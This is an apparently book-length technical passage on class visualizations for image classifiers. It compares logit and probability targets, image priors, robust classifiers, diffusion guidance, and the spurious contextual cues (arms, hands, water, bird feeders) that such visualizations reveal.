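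Suppose the logit map for "tiger cat" has the value 3 on the cat and 2 on the dog, while the map for "boxer" has 1 on the cat and 6 on the dog. The "tiger cat" logit map highlights both animals. If these two classes share almost all the probability, the probability map for "tiger cat" is proportional to the difference between the logit maps, which is 2 on the cat and −4 on the dog. GradCAM sets the negative value to zero, so only the cat remains. The "boxer" map highlights mainly the dog whether the target is the logit or the probability, because the dog is much stronger evidence for "boxer" than the cat is. Adding the same grid of numbers to every logit map leaves these differences unchanged, so shift invariance isn't a problem for the probability maps.

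A class visualization that maximizes the probability involves the same subtraction at every step. If the run starts from noise, though, there may at first be no strong competing class like the boxer to subtract.

### Subtracting a chosen rival

A logit difference explicitly compares the target class c with other classes. One can choose a rival class r and maximize z_c − z_r, or maximize z_c minus the average of all logits. Any shift g(x) added to every logit cancels, since (z_c + g) − (z_r + g) = z_c − z_r. The difference z_c − z_r equals log(p_c/p_r), so the probabilities determine it. Like the logit's gradient, its gradient does not fade as p_c approaches 1. With respect to the last layer's input, the gradient points along w_c − w_r throughout the run.

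*Finer-CAM* (2025) makes saliency maps for classes that look alike, using the difference between the target class's logit and that of a reference class. The user chooses the reference class, and this choice affects which regions of the photograph the map highlights. The user can also set how much of the reference logit to subtract, from none to all of it, or combine comparisons with several similar classes.

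The antelope example shows how the choice of target affects a class visualization. Suppose the classifier has a third class, "ram", with a weight of 0 for a fawn coat and 1.5 for bent horns. All features and logits start at zero, and a prior limits the length of the total change in the features to 3. Each row below gives the best result for one target.

| What the optimizer maximizes | Change in coat and horns | Hartebeest logit | Impala logit | Ram logit | Hartebeest probability |
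|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartebeest logit | 2.68, 1.34 | 6.71 | 7.38 | 2.01 | 0.34 |
| Hartebeest minus impala | −1.66, 2.50 | −0.83 | −6.24 | 3.74 | 0.01 |
| Hartebeest minus half of impala | 1.11, 2.79 | 5.01 | 1.95 | 4.18 | 0.68 |
| Hartebeest minus the average | 2.12, 2.12 | 6.36 | 5.30 | 3.18 | 0.72 |
| Hartebeest log-probability | 1.70, 2.47 | 5.87 | 3.85 | 3.71 | 0.80 |

Subtracting the full impala logit puts the hartebeest logit far above the impala logit, but the classifier now labels the image "ram". The objective did not include the ram logit, so the optimizer was free to add horns that raise it too. The hartebeest logit has also fallen slightly, because removing the coat lowers both logits but lowers the impala's more. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of suppression, and a logit difference can make it worse than the probability does. The probability gives a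 competing class less weight as its logit falls behind, whereas the difference keeps subtracting the full impala logit even when it is already far below the hartebeest logit.

Subtracting half of the impala logit gives a much better result in this example, but half of the shift g remains, so the picture again depends on the zero point. Adding 2 to every class's coat weight changes no probability, but it raises the coat value in the half-strength direction from 0.5 to 1.5, while the horns value stays at 1.25. The direction for the full difference doesn't change.

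Subtracting the average works well here only because two of the three classes are antelopes and the third also has horns. If the classifier had another 997 classes with no weight on either feature, the average would be close to zero, and subtracting it would give almost the same picture as the logit alone, with the impala in front. Subtracting the average therefore sets the zero point but does little to separate a class from a few similar classes.

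Maximizing the difference between a class's logit and one rival's also leaves out whatever the two classes have in common. If a long face and thin legs raise the hartebeest and impala logits equally, drawing them doesn't change the difference, and neither does drawing a background that the two classes share. The picture may therefore show how the classifier tells a hartebeest from an impala but not look much like an antelope. This may be useful to someone who wants to know why a classifier confuses two classes, but a person who has never seen a hartebeest would learn little about the animal from it.

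Choosing the rival is a further difficulty, because an ImageNet class has 999 of them and the closest one can change during the run. The probability depends on all the differences together, as Setpal and Liu show for their heat maps:

p_c = 1 / (1 + sum_{j≠c} exp(−(z_c − z_j)))

A rival class contributes a lot to the sum if its logit is close to or above the target's, and almost nothing if it is far below. In the table, maximizing the log-probability leaves the hartebeest logit about 2 above those of both the impala and the ram, without either rival having to be specified in advance.

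## Why do strong image priors and robust classifiers make probability targets work?

A class probability compares classes with one another, but it does not measure whether an image looks like a photograph. Bayes' rule has a separate term for that. For an image x and a class c,

log p(x|c) = log p(x) + log p(c|x) + constant

Here p(x|c) describes how common x is among images of class c, and p(x) how common it is among all images. The classifier's softmax probability p_c is its estimate of p(c|x). The constant depends only on how common the class is. If a separate model supplies log p(x), the classifier only has to supply log p_c. Using the logit instead adds an unwanted LogSumExp term, because z_c = log p_c + LogSumExp(z).

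Suppose that pictures of zebras and horses differ only in a stripe score x, and that both animals are equally common. The scores follow a bell curve centered on 1 for zebras and −1 for horses, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The correct probability of "zebra" is then 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). Classifier A's logits are x for "zebra" and −x for "horse". Classifier B's are −(x − 1)²/2 for "zebra" and −(x + 1)²/2 for "horse". In both classifiers, the zebra logit minus the horse logit is 2x, so both give the correct probabilities.

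| What the optimizer maximizes | Best stripe score, classifier A | Best stripe score, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra logit | No limit | 1 |
| Zebra log-probability | No limit | No limit |
| log p(x) + zebra logit | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| log p(x) + zebra log-probability | 1 | 1 |

The most typical zebra has a score of 1, and only the last objective peaks there with both classifiers. Without log p(x), the log-probability keeps rising as the optimizer adds stripes, because each extra stripe makes a horse less likely. Classifier B's logit peaks at 1 without log p(x) because it already contains the image prior. Adding log p(x) counts the prior twice and moves the peak towards 0, the most common score for horses and zebras combined.

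### The Plug and Play sampler

Nguyen and colleagues turned Bayes' rule into a working method in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. It is a sampler, which moves from one likely image to another, whereas an optimizer searches for a single best one. Each step is

x_new = x + ε₁·∇log p(x) + ε₂·∇log p(c|x) + random noise of size ε₃

The first gradient moves the image towards a more typical picture, regardless of class. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from images, can estimate this gradient. The estimate is roughly the difference between the denoised image and the current one (denoised minus current), divided by the variance of the training noise. The second gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen class. The sampler's own noise stops it from settling on one image.

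In theory the two gradients should have the same multiplier, but Nguyen and his colleagues found that separate multipliers worked better. Making ε₂ larger than ε₁ amounts to raising p(c|x) to a power above 1, which favours images with an especially high p(c|x).

Older methods correspond to particular settings of the three multipliers. Gradient ascent without a prior has ε₁ = ε₃ = 0, which treats every possible image as equally likely and leads to fooling images. An L2 penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on the average photograph. The paper then tried several learned priors.

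| Prior | Result |
|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder for pixels | Images became blurry and changed little over hundreds of steps |
| Image generator with no learned prior on its input | Realistic images, but often the same one after many steps |
| Generator, with a separate autoencoder for its input | Faster change, but little gain in quality or variety |
| Generator, with the generator and its encoder serving as the autoencoder | The most realistic images, with much more variety |

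The generator in the last three rows turns a list of 4,096 features into an image, and an encoder, part of AlexNet, turns images back into such features. In the best version, ε₁ was 0.00001 and ε₂ was 1. When ε₁ was too large, the sampler drifted between generic images that no longer showed the target class.

Another classifier assigned 59.6% of the best version's images to the intended class, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. The generated images of a class also varied less than real photographs of it. Even this prior did not always prevent fooling images. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some unrecognizable images still received high scores for the requested caption.

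These experiments used only the log-probability. They show that it works with a strong prior, but not that it works better than the logit, since an earlier method with the same kind of generator also worked well with logits.

### An image prior inside the logits

Classifier B's logit contained its own image prior. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read the logits of any classifier in this way. An energy-based model gives each input a number, its energy, and treats inputs with lower energy as more probable. If −z_c is the energy of image x together with label c, then

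p(x, c) = exp(z_c)/Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all images and labels add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z for real images, but it is the same for all of them, so it has no effect on gradients. Summing over the classes gives p(x) = sum_j exp(z_j)/Z. Taking logarithms gives

- z_c = log p(x, c) + log Z
- LogSumExp(z) = log p(x) + log Z

Subtracting the second line from the first gives log p(c|x), the log-probability. On this reading, a logit target includes an image prior that a probability target removes. This would be a new explanation for the poor probability images of 2013, since Simonyan and colleagues may have lost a useful prior when they switched from the logit to the probability.

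But ordinary training doesn't push a classifier toward a good prior, because shift invariance means the LogSumExp can change by any amount from image to image without affecting the training loss. Evans (2019) points out in a footnote to *Sensory Optimization* that one can tell zebras from horses by their stripes without being able to draw either animal. Classifier A is an extreme case because its LogSumExp, log(exp(x) + exp(−x)), keeps rising as x moves away from 0 in either direction. Read as a prior, it makes absurdly striped animals the most likely images.

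When researchers maximize a logit without any constraint, they get static, which is further evidence that the built-in prior is usually poor. That prior could still help a little when combined with an external one.

### Training a classifier to model images

Grathwohl and colleagues added a second term to the usual loss to train the LogSumExp to be a useful prior. During training, their method generates images by following the gradient of the LogSumExp and adding noise at each step, much as in activation maximization. It then adjusts the weights to raise the LogSumExp on real photographs and lower it on the generated images. As a result, patterns that raise the LogSumExp but do not occur in photographs tend to lose their effect.

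They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The classifier was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 95.8% for a standard one. Most of the difference came from removing the network's normalization layers, which the researchers did for other reasons. The generated images scored 8.76 on the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels images confidently and the images cover many classes. A network trained only to generate images scored 8.59. However, that network did much better on FID, which measures distance from real photographs, scoring 25.5 against 38.4.

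In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained eleven networks with the same architecture, varying only the balance between the two parts of the loss, from α = 0 (classification only) to α = 1 (image modelling only). They then took pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and changed them step by step to raise each network's log p(x).

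These changes made the network more likely to classify the picture by its shape when α was at least 0.3, but had almost no effect when α was 0. The ordinary classifier's prior evidently did not favour coherent shapes, as expected if training had not shaped that prior. The runs used the LogSumExp rather than a class logit, so they tested the built-in prior separately from any class target. The ImageNet networks also worked on the compressed output of a pretrained autoencoder, which may account for some of the images' realism.

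Training more on modelling images did not always help. The researchers also compared the networks' heat maps with regions that people had marked as useful for recognizing an object. The match was best at α = 0.3, and the maps became less focused at higher values. A network can therefore gain a better image prior while losing some of its ability to pick out what distinguishes a class.

### Class images from robust classifiers

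Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, produced recognizable class images without a generator or smoothness penalty. They used robust classifiers, which keep their answers under small adversarial changes to the input. To train one on ImageNet, they altered each photograph in seven small steps to increase the loss, up to a total distance of 3, and trained the network on the altered photographs.

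To make an image of a class, they drew a starting image from a normal distribution fitted to low-resolution versions of that class's training photographs. They then changed the image in 60 steps to lower the loss for that class, keeping it within a distance of 40 from the starting image.

The target was almost certainly the log-probability. The paper describes this as maximizing a "class score", which could mean the logit, but the formula minimizes the loss for the chosen label, and the paper identifies this loss as cross-entropy when it uses the same method to fill in missing parts of photographs.

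| ImageNet images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.9 | Not given |
| BigGAN, a leading image generator in 2019 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |

The robust classifier did better than BigGAN on the Inception Score but far worse on FID, which compares images with real photographs more directly. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. The Inception Score is higher when another network labels images confidently, so it favours images optimized to produce confidence. The robust classifier's images were still clearly recognizable, although it labelled only 45% of photographs correctly.

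Robust training probably helps because it removes the easiest ways to raise a probability. Suppose a faint noise pattern of length 1 raises the log-odds of "zebra" by 10 in an ordinary classifier, while a visible change of the same length, such as broader stripes, raises them by 1. The optimizer will add noise. In robust training, the same noise at a length of 3 could shift the log-odds by 30 and make the classifier give wrong answers, so the network has to stop relying on it, which leaves broader stripes as the quickest way to raise the probability.

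Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that robust training is related to their own method. Both repeatedly find images that activate the network in unwanted ways and then weaken its response to them, but robust training searches only very close to real photographs.

Two image priors, along with robustness, kept these images natural. The starting image already had the typical colours and rough layout of its class, and the distance limit kept the optimizer from moving too far from it. Santurkar and colleagues chose these priors for their simplicity. They did not compare the log-probability with the logit, so the logit might have worked just as well.

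### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, introduced classifier guidance, the method that Tan later used for 3D shapes. It steers a diffusion model towards a class while the model turns noise into an image. At each step, the diffusion model proposes an average next image, μ. Guidance changes this to

μ + s·σ²·∇log p(c|x)

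where σ² is the variance of the noise at that step and s sets the strength of the guidance. The sampler then adds random noise. These are the same three ingredients as in the Plug and Play sampler, with a diffusion model as a much stronger prior.

*Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports FID scores for ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels.

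| Guidance | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 5.91 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, trained on noisy images | 2.97 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.43 |
| Ordinary ResNet-101, with Ma and colleagues' adjustments | 2.19 |

Following the gradient of the log-probability clearly improved the images, but it also makes them less varied, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes. One reason is that multiplying the log-probability by s is the same as raising the probability to the power s. If two zebra pictures have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, the first has only a 10% advantage when s = 1, but an advantage of a factor of 2.6 when s = 10. As s grows, the sampler increasingly favours the pictures to which the classifier assigns the highest probabilities.

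Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, observe that classifier guidance can resemble an adversarial attack on the classifier. A robust classifier should make such an attack harder. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a robust classifier gives more informative gradients and better images than an ordinary one when both are used with the same starting noise and the same class.

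Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They used Bayes' rule to estimate the gradient of log p(c|x) from the difference between the outputs of a class-conditional diffusion model and an unconditional one. This works very well for generating images, but it leaves no classifier to visualize.

### How much of the LogSumExp to subtract

Ma and colleagues tested targets between the log-probability and the logit. They maximized

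z_c − log sum_j exp(τ·z_j)

where τ is a number they could choose. At τ = 1 this is the log-probability. At τ = 0 the second term is a constant, which leaves only the logit. They kept the diffusion prior and varied τ.

| τ | FID |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.20 |
| 0.8 | 5.62 |
| 0.7 | 5.45 |
| 0.5 | 5.27 |
| 0.3 | 5.30 |

Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 improved FID by 15%. Replacing the classifier's activation function with a smoother one had improved it by 8%, from 7.17 to 6.61. The best result came from a target that kept part of the LogSumExp, but the table does not include the pure logit.

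The number τ does more than scale the LogSumExp. The gradient of the new target is

∇z_c − τ·sum_j q_j∇z_j

where q_j is the softmax of the logits after multiplying them by τ. A lower τ therefore reduces the total weight of the second term and also spreads it more evenly among the classes. Suppose only two classes matter, and the target has a probability of 0.99. At τ = 1, the target's logit has a weight of 0.01 and the rival's a weight of −0.01, so the guidance has almost disappeared. At τ = 0.5, the weights are about 0.55 and −0.05. The optimizer still raises the target's logit strongly and hardly tries to lower the rival's.

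Ma and colleagues saw this difference in images of a dog. With the ordinary log-probability, the classifier's gradient faded during the last 50 of 250 steps. At τ = 0.5, it kept following the dog's outline. They explain the improvement with an example similar to the zebra and horse example. When each class follows a bell curve, the gradient of log p(x, c) points to the centre of the class, while the gradient of p(c|x) can point away from all real examples.

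That explanation is incomplete, because the diffusion model already supplies log p(x). If both models were perfect and the sampler followed Bayes' rule exactly, the log-probability would be the right target, and adding back part of the classifier's prior would distort the result. Imperfect classifiers may explain some of the gain. Ma and colleagues compared three classifiers and found that images were better when the classifier's probabilities matched its accuracy more closely during sampling. Lowering τ also makes the guidance stronger overall late in sampling, which could improve FID even if the gradient's direction is no better.

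### Details that come from the prior

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a more powerful prior is more likely to add details that do not come from the classifier. In the Plug and Play images of volcanoes, for example, some volcanoes erupt and others are dormant, and the skies range from midday blue through sunset to black. The sunsets could appear because the classifier associates them with volcanoes, but a sampler that includes them only because they are common in landscape photographs would produce the same pictures.

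The log-probability can make this worse than the logit does, because its gradient fades as p_c approaches 1 and the logit's doesn't. Once the classifier is nearly certain, almost every further change comes from the prior. This is correct under Bayes' rule, since the image already belongs to the class and only needs to look natural. But it means that the most convincing details may show little about what the classifier has learned.

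Priors differ in how strongly they constrain the image. The survey reports that an earlier generator of the same kind could also produce blurred, cut-up and wrongly coloured images, so it did not force every picture to look realistic. When the researchers trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the visualizations showed the swapped colours. In the 2016 experiments, a generator trained on ImageNet also drew alleys and hotel rooms for a scene classifier, although it had never been trained on those classes. But it did badly when the requested caption mentioned giraffes or people, which were not in its training categories. If such a picture looks wrong, the generator may be at fault even if the classifier recognizes the class well.

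One can check a detail by painting it out and measuring the change in the class's log-odds. If removing the sunset leaves the log-odds of "volcano" unchanged, the sunset probably came from the prior. One can also run the same classifier with a different generator, although generators trained on similar photographs may add the same details.

Robust classifiers reduce this problem because no second network generates the image. Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn zebras into horses with a classifier trained only on those two animals. One version, trained to resist a different kind of small change, failed and appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. They could trace the sky to the classifier and its training photographs because no generator was involved. But robust training changes the classifier, so the images show what the robust version has learned, and an ordinary classifier trained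 on the same photographs may use different features.

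## Which background and contextual cues do class visualizations reveal?

Class visualizations often contain things that are not part of the class. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) showed images they had optimized for the class "dumbbell". The dumbbells were recognizable, but muscular arms were holding them. They started from random noise and used a prior that kept neighbouring pixels similar, but did not specify the network or whether they maximized the logit or the probability. They suggested that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm, but reported no test of this.

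An arm in a dumbbell image could be evidence for three different claims:

- Arms raise the "dumbbell" score. The image is direct evidence of this, unless the prior added the arm.
- The classifier depends on arms. To show this, someone has to remove the arms from photographs of dumbbells and find that the classifier becomes much less confident or changes its answer.
- The dependence causes errors. This takes photographs that the classifier gets wrong because of it, such as a dumbbell alone on the floor that it fails to recognize, or a bare arm that it labels "dumbbell".

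The 2015 images support only the claim about the score.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar case that they did test on a photograph. They used an image generator as the prior and optimized images until LRCN, an image-captioning network, produced the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees, but no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which LRCN had captioned correctly. The new caption still mentioned a bird, so the branch was enough to cause an error, at least in this photograph. The researchers could not tell whether the association came from the part of the network that processes the image or the part that writes the sentence.

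The same survey's experiment with swapped colour channels shows that class images can also reveal a mistake that affects every class. The researchers simulated a software bug that silently reorders the colour channels of every photograph. Accuracy might not reveal such a bug, because it would affect training and test photographs alike, but the logit images of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, revealed the swap. However, the researchers had planted the problem themselves, so they knew what to look for.

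### Hands, noodles and baseballs

In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an ImageNet classifier, and found channels for hands where they had expected channels for a fish. Their software runs the photographs of a class through the network, counts how often each channel is among the most active, and identifies which channels contribute most to those in the next layer. It then shows a feature visualization of each important channel, rather than optimizing an image for the class.

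For the tench, a yellow-brown fish, the early layers had many channels for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water. Channels for fish and scales first appeared in a middle layer, and they responded to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. Hohman and his co-authors found that most of the training photographs showed a person holding the fish. For comparison, they looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, and found no channels for people.

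The comparison suggests that the hands came from the photographs and not from the software. But the software would count hand channels for any class whose photographs often contain hands, even if those channels hardly affected the class's logit. Hohman and colleagues did not test whether the network still recognized the fish when the hands were covered or removed. The activity of hand channels on photographs of tench is therefore weaker evidence that hands affect the tench logit than a logit image containing hands would be.

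In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) estimated effects on the logits of the same network. They collected activations, the outputs of a layer at one position in the image, from one million training photographs. They averaged similar activations and optimized an image for each average. They then estimated how much each average contributes to a class's logit by multiplying the average by the gradient of that logit. Averages whose images showed open water without animals contributed to the logits of "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", among others.

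They then compared pairs of similar classes by subtracting one class's contributions from the other's:

- "Frying pan" and "wok" differed in the food. Something like noodles counted towards "wok".
- "Snorkel" and "scuba diver" differed in a round, shiny piece of metal, which also counted strongly towards "steam locomotive". The network apparently used the same features for air tanks as for locomotives.
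- "Grey whale" and "great white shark" differed in a pattern of red and white, which fitted both a shark's open mouth and the stitching on a baseball.

Only the noodles are a contextual cue in the usual sense. The other two are lookalikes that contribute to a class because they resemble part of the object or its equipment. Carter and his co-authors tested all three by pasting small pictures into photographs. A small baseball changed the classifier's answer for a photograph of a grey whale to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Pasting in noodles worked less well.

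The researchers tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs, and the network switched to the intended class about 40% of the time. This rose to about half the time when they could also choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to make sure that it did more than hide part of the original object. The tests show that the cues can cause errors, but only in collages that would rarely occur in practice.

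### A shared background can disappear

Water contributes to the logits of many sea animals at once. Like fur among dog breeds, a cue that several classes share may do little for the target's probability. An invented classifier shows how much this can change a class visualization. Its features measure how much cow, sheep, camel, grass and desert an image contains, and its logits are

z_cow = 2·cow + 1.5·grass

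z_sheep = 2·sheep + 1.5·grass

z_camel = 2·camel + 1.5·desert

The gradient of the cow's log-probability is the gradient of the cow logit minus the probability-weighted average of all three logit gradients. The table shows which way each target moves the features.

| What the optimizer maximizes | Cow | Grass | Sheep | Camel | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow logit | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
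| Cow log-probability, all classes at 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| Cow log-probability, cow and sheep at 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow log-probability, cow and camel at 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

When the target is the logit, the optimizer always adds cow features and grass in the ratio 2 to 1.5. When the target is the log-probability, the gradient for grass is 1.5 times the camel's probability, because grass raises the cow and sheep logits equally and so makes the cow more likely only relative to the camel. If the camel is the only rival, the ratio is still 2 to 1.5. If the sheep is the only rival, the optimizer adds no grass and removes sheep features instead.

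If a run starts with equal probabilities for cow, sheep and camel, sheep soon becomes the main competing class, because the grass that the optimizer adds at first raises the sheep logit but not the camel logit. The optimizer then adds less and less grass for each unit of cow, so the finished image could show a cow with little background.

The classifier's outputs for five pictures show that it uses grass. A whole cow has the value 1, a half-hidden cow 0.5, and a full background 1.

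| Picture | Cow probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.86 | Cow |
| Cow on a plain background | 0.79 | Cow |
| Cow in a desert | 0.57 | Cow |
| Half-hidden cow on grass | 0.69 | Cow |
| Half-hidden cow in a desert | 0.33 | Camel |

The table also shows how the three claims differ. Grass always adds 1.5 to the cow logit. The classifier depends on the background, since moving the whole cow from grass to desert lowers the cow probability from 0.86 to 0.57. This dependence causes an error only when the cow is also hard to see. Someone who saw only a probability image made with sheep as the main rival class would wrongly conclude that grass played no part.

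Logit images can also miss the grass, because softmax is shift-invariant. Subtracting 1.5·grass from all three logits leaves the cow logit as 2·cow, so the logit image of a cow would contain no grass, although the classifier's probabilities would not change. The only sign of the cue would be that grass was suppressed in the logit image of a camel, which is hard to notice.

The choice between logit and probability also matters for the dumbbell images. ImageNet has a "barbell" class, whose photographs probably show many people lifting. If Mordvintsev and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier and maximized the probability, arms should have appeared only if they raised the "dumbbell" logit more than the logits of its strongest rivals. If the team maximized the logit, arms could have appeared even while raising the "barbell" logit just as much.

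A probability target can also bring out cues that distinguish two closely competing classes. Food in general presumably raises the logits of both "wok" and "frying pan", so it would barely increase the probability of "wok" when "frying pan" is the main competitor. Noodles would still increase that probability because they raise the "wok" logit more.

### Searching ImageNet for contextual cues

People found the dumbbell and tench examples because they happened to look at those classes. Singla and Feizi (2021) searched more systematically in *Salient ImageNet*. They selected 232 ImageNet classes, combining those on which several classifiers did best and worst. They used a robust ResNet-50 because the last-layer features of robust classifiers often correspond to things people can recognize.

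For each class, five online workers judged each of the five features that contributed most to the logit. A feature's contribution was its average value times its weight. The workers saw the five photographs that activated the feature most, heat maps of where it was active, and versions of the photographs that an optimizer had changed to increase it. The optimized versions helped when a heat map was ambiguous. In one photograph, the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the optimized version showed that the feature responded to the wires.

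By majority vote, the workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be background or separate objects, such as the fingers in photographs of a "band aid". Ninety-three classes had at least one such feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", the workers put all five features in this group. Singla and Feizi call these features spurious, but the vote shows only that they are contextual. The features raise the logit, though the vote does not measure how much the classifier's answers depend on them.

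Singla and Feizi measured dependence on a feature by adding noise to the regions where it was active and recording the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. They used the 65 photographs that most activated the feature among the class's training images. For "drake", a male duck, the accuracy was 95.4% without noise. Noise on contextual regions such as the water lowered it by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some contextual region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

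This is strong evidence that the classifier's outputs depend on what those regions look like, but weaker evidence that it needs water to recognize a drake. Noise doesn't just remove the water. It may also make the water resemble something else, which would then count towards another class. Other water birds probably share the cue, so a probability image of a drake might leave out the water, as with the grass behind the cow.

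In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that can make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. They distinguish correlated features, which often appear with a class, from spurious features, which the classifier has learned to associate with it. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough by itself to make the classifier choose the class.

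1. For each training photograph of a class, they multiplied each last-layer feature by its weight for that class. Apart from a constant, these products add up to the class's logit.
2. They used principal component analysis to find groups of products that rise and fall together across the photographs. This splits the logit into components, which often correspond to different kinds of photograph. One component for "hummingbird" captured bird feeders, which are fully visible in about 15% of the training photographs.
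3. For each of the 128 components that varied most, they started from a uniform grey image and changed it in 200 steps to maximize that component alone. They used a robust classifier and limited the total change to a distance of 30.
4. They kept the ten components whose images had the highest probability for the class.
5. A person inspected the ten images, together with heat maps and the training photographs that activated each component most. The person marked a component if all of these mainly showed something other than the object.

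The researchers optimized the images for only a part of the logit, but chose among the finished images by probability. This removes components that raise the logits of many classes equally, since their images would not get a high probability for any one class. The search could therefore miss a shared background, like the grass behind cows and sheep, even if the classifier depended on it.

Inspecting all the classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 components in 233 classes remained. Neuhaus and his co-authors report that Singla and Feizi's approach, extended to all of ImageNet, had found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. That approach used looser criteria and did not require the cue to produce the answer by itself, so the larger number does not mean it is more sensitive.

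### Photographs with the cue but not the object

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contain a cue without the object. They sorted nine million photographs by how strongly each activated a component and inspected the top ones. Four classifiers, three of them not robust, labelled photographs of graffiti as "freight car", plants as "koala", and bird feeders or red flowers as "hummingbird". The cues found in one robust classifier also caused errors in non-robust ones, which suggests that the cues come largely from the training photographs.

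ImageNet has no class for graffiti, so the classifiers had no better label for it than "freight car", and the usual test photographs would not reveal the problem. Other predictions were clearly wrong even by ImageNet's own labels. The classifiers labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also a class. Jets of water appear more often in photographs of fireboats than in photographs of fountains, and the classifiers labelled many fountains with jets "fireboat".

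The researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues to make a set called Spurious ImageNet. They scored a classifier by how likely it is to give a higher class probability to a real photograph of the class than to a photograph with only the cue. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5. They also tried a simple repair that removes the marked components from the logit whenever those components would raise it.

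| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G, a much larger model | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags. This probably helped, but the classifiers still often mislabelled photographs of flags as "flagpole" and shop fronts as "bookshop". The scores do not measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the researchers included only photographs that at least two of the four classifiers had labelled as the class.

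The repair lowered the robust classifier's accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. One reason is that for classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", the standard cropping often removes the object from the test photographs. Before the repair, the classifier got some of these photographs right from the surroundings alone.

Those measurements date from 2022 and 2023, but newer work describes the same problem. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) treats reliance on backgrounds as a well-known tendency of networks trained in the standard way that makes them less accurate when conditions change. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds spurious cues for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a vision transformer without human inspection, by comparing how strongly the network relies on a feature with how often the feature occurs with the class. A feature that often occurs with the class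 is considered causal if the network relies on it and non-discriminative if the network does not.

That comparison could show whether the hand channels matter for tench, which the counts in *Summit* could not. But most tench in ImageNet are in somebody's hands, so on those photographs the method would class hands as causal if the network relied on them. Showing that hands are a spurious cue would require photographs of tench in other settings.

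### Images from diffusion models

Diffusion models have made it easier to see when the object is missing from a class visualization, because the result looks like a photograph. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) optimized the numerical prompt of a text-to-image model to maximize the log-probability of a class, drawing new random noise at every step so that the prompt would work for many images. For a robust ResNet-50, the images for "padlock" showed a pattern of wood and no padlock.

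They also automated the judgement that Singla and Feizi had left to online workers. For each of a class's five strongest features, they optimized a prompt to raise both the feature and the class's log-probability. They included the log-probability because one feature usually contributes to several classes, and an image optimized for the feature alone might show an object from another class. A second model searched ten of the resulting images for the object named by the class. If the object covered too small a share of the pixels on average, they labelled the feature spurious.

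As with any generator, the text-to-image model's prior can make the results misleading. A good feature may look spurious if the model cannot draw an unusual object, and the test may miss a spurious feature if the model usually draws the object together with the cue.

DEXTER, by Carnemolla and colleagues, optimizes a prompt of ordinary words, so people can read the cues as well as see them. For "dog sled", the words and images for a robust ResNet-50's five most active features did not include a sled. The researchers also generated 100 images for each of 30 classes, 15 with contextual features and 15 whose features belonged to the object, and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class.

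| Prompt | Classes with contextual features | Classes with object features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DEXTER's optimized words | 63.0 | 87.9 |

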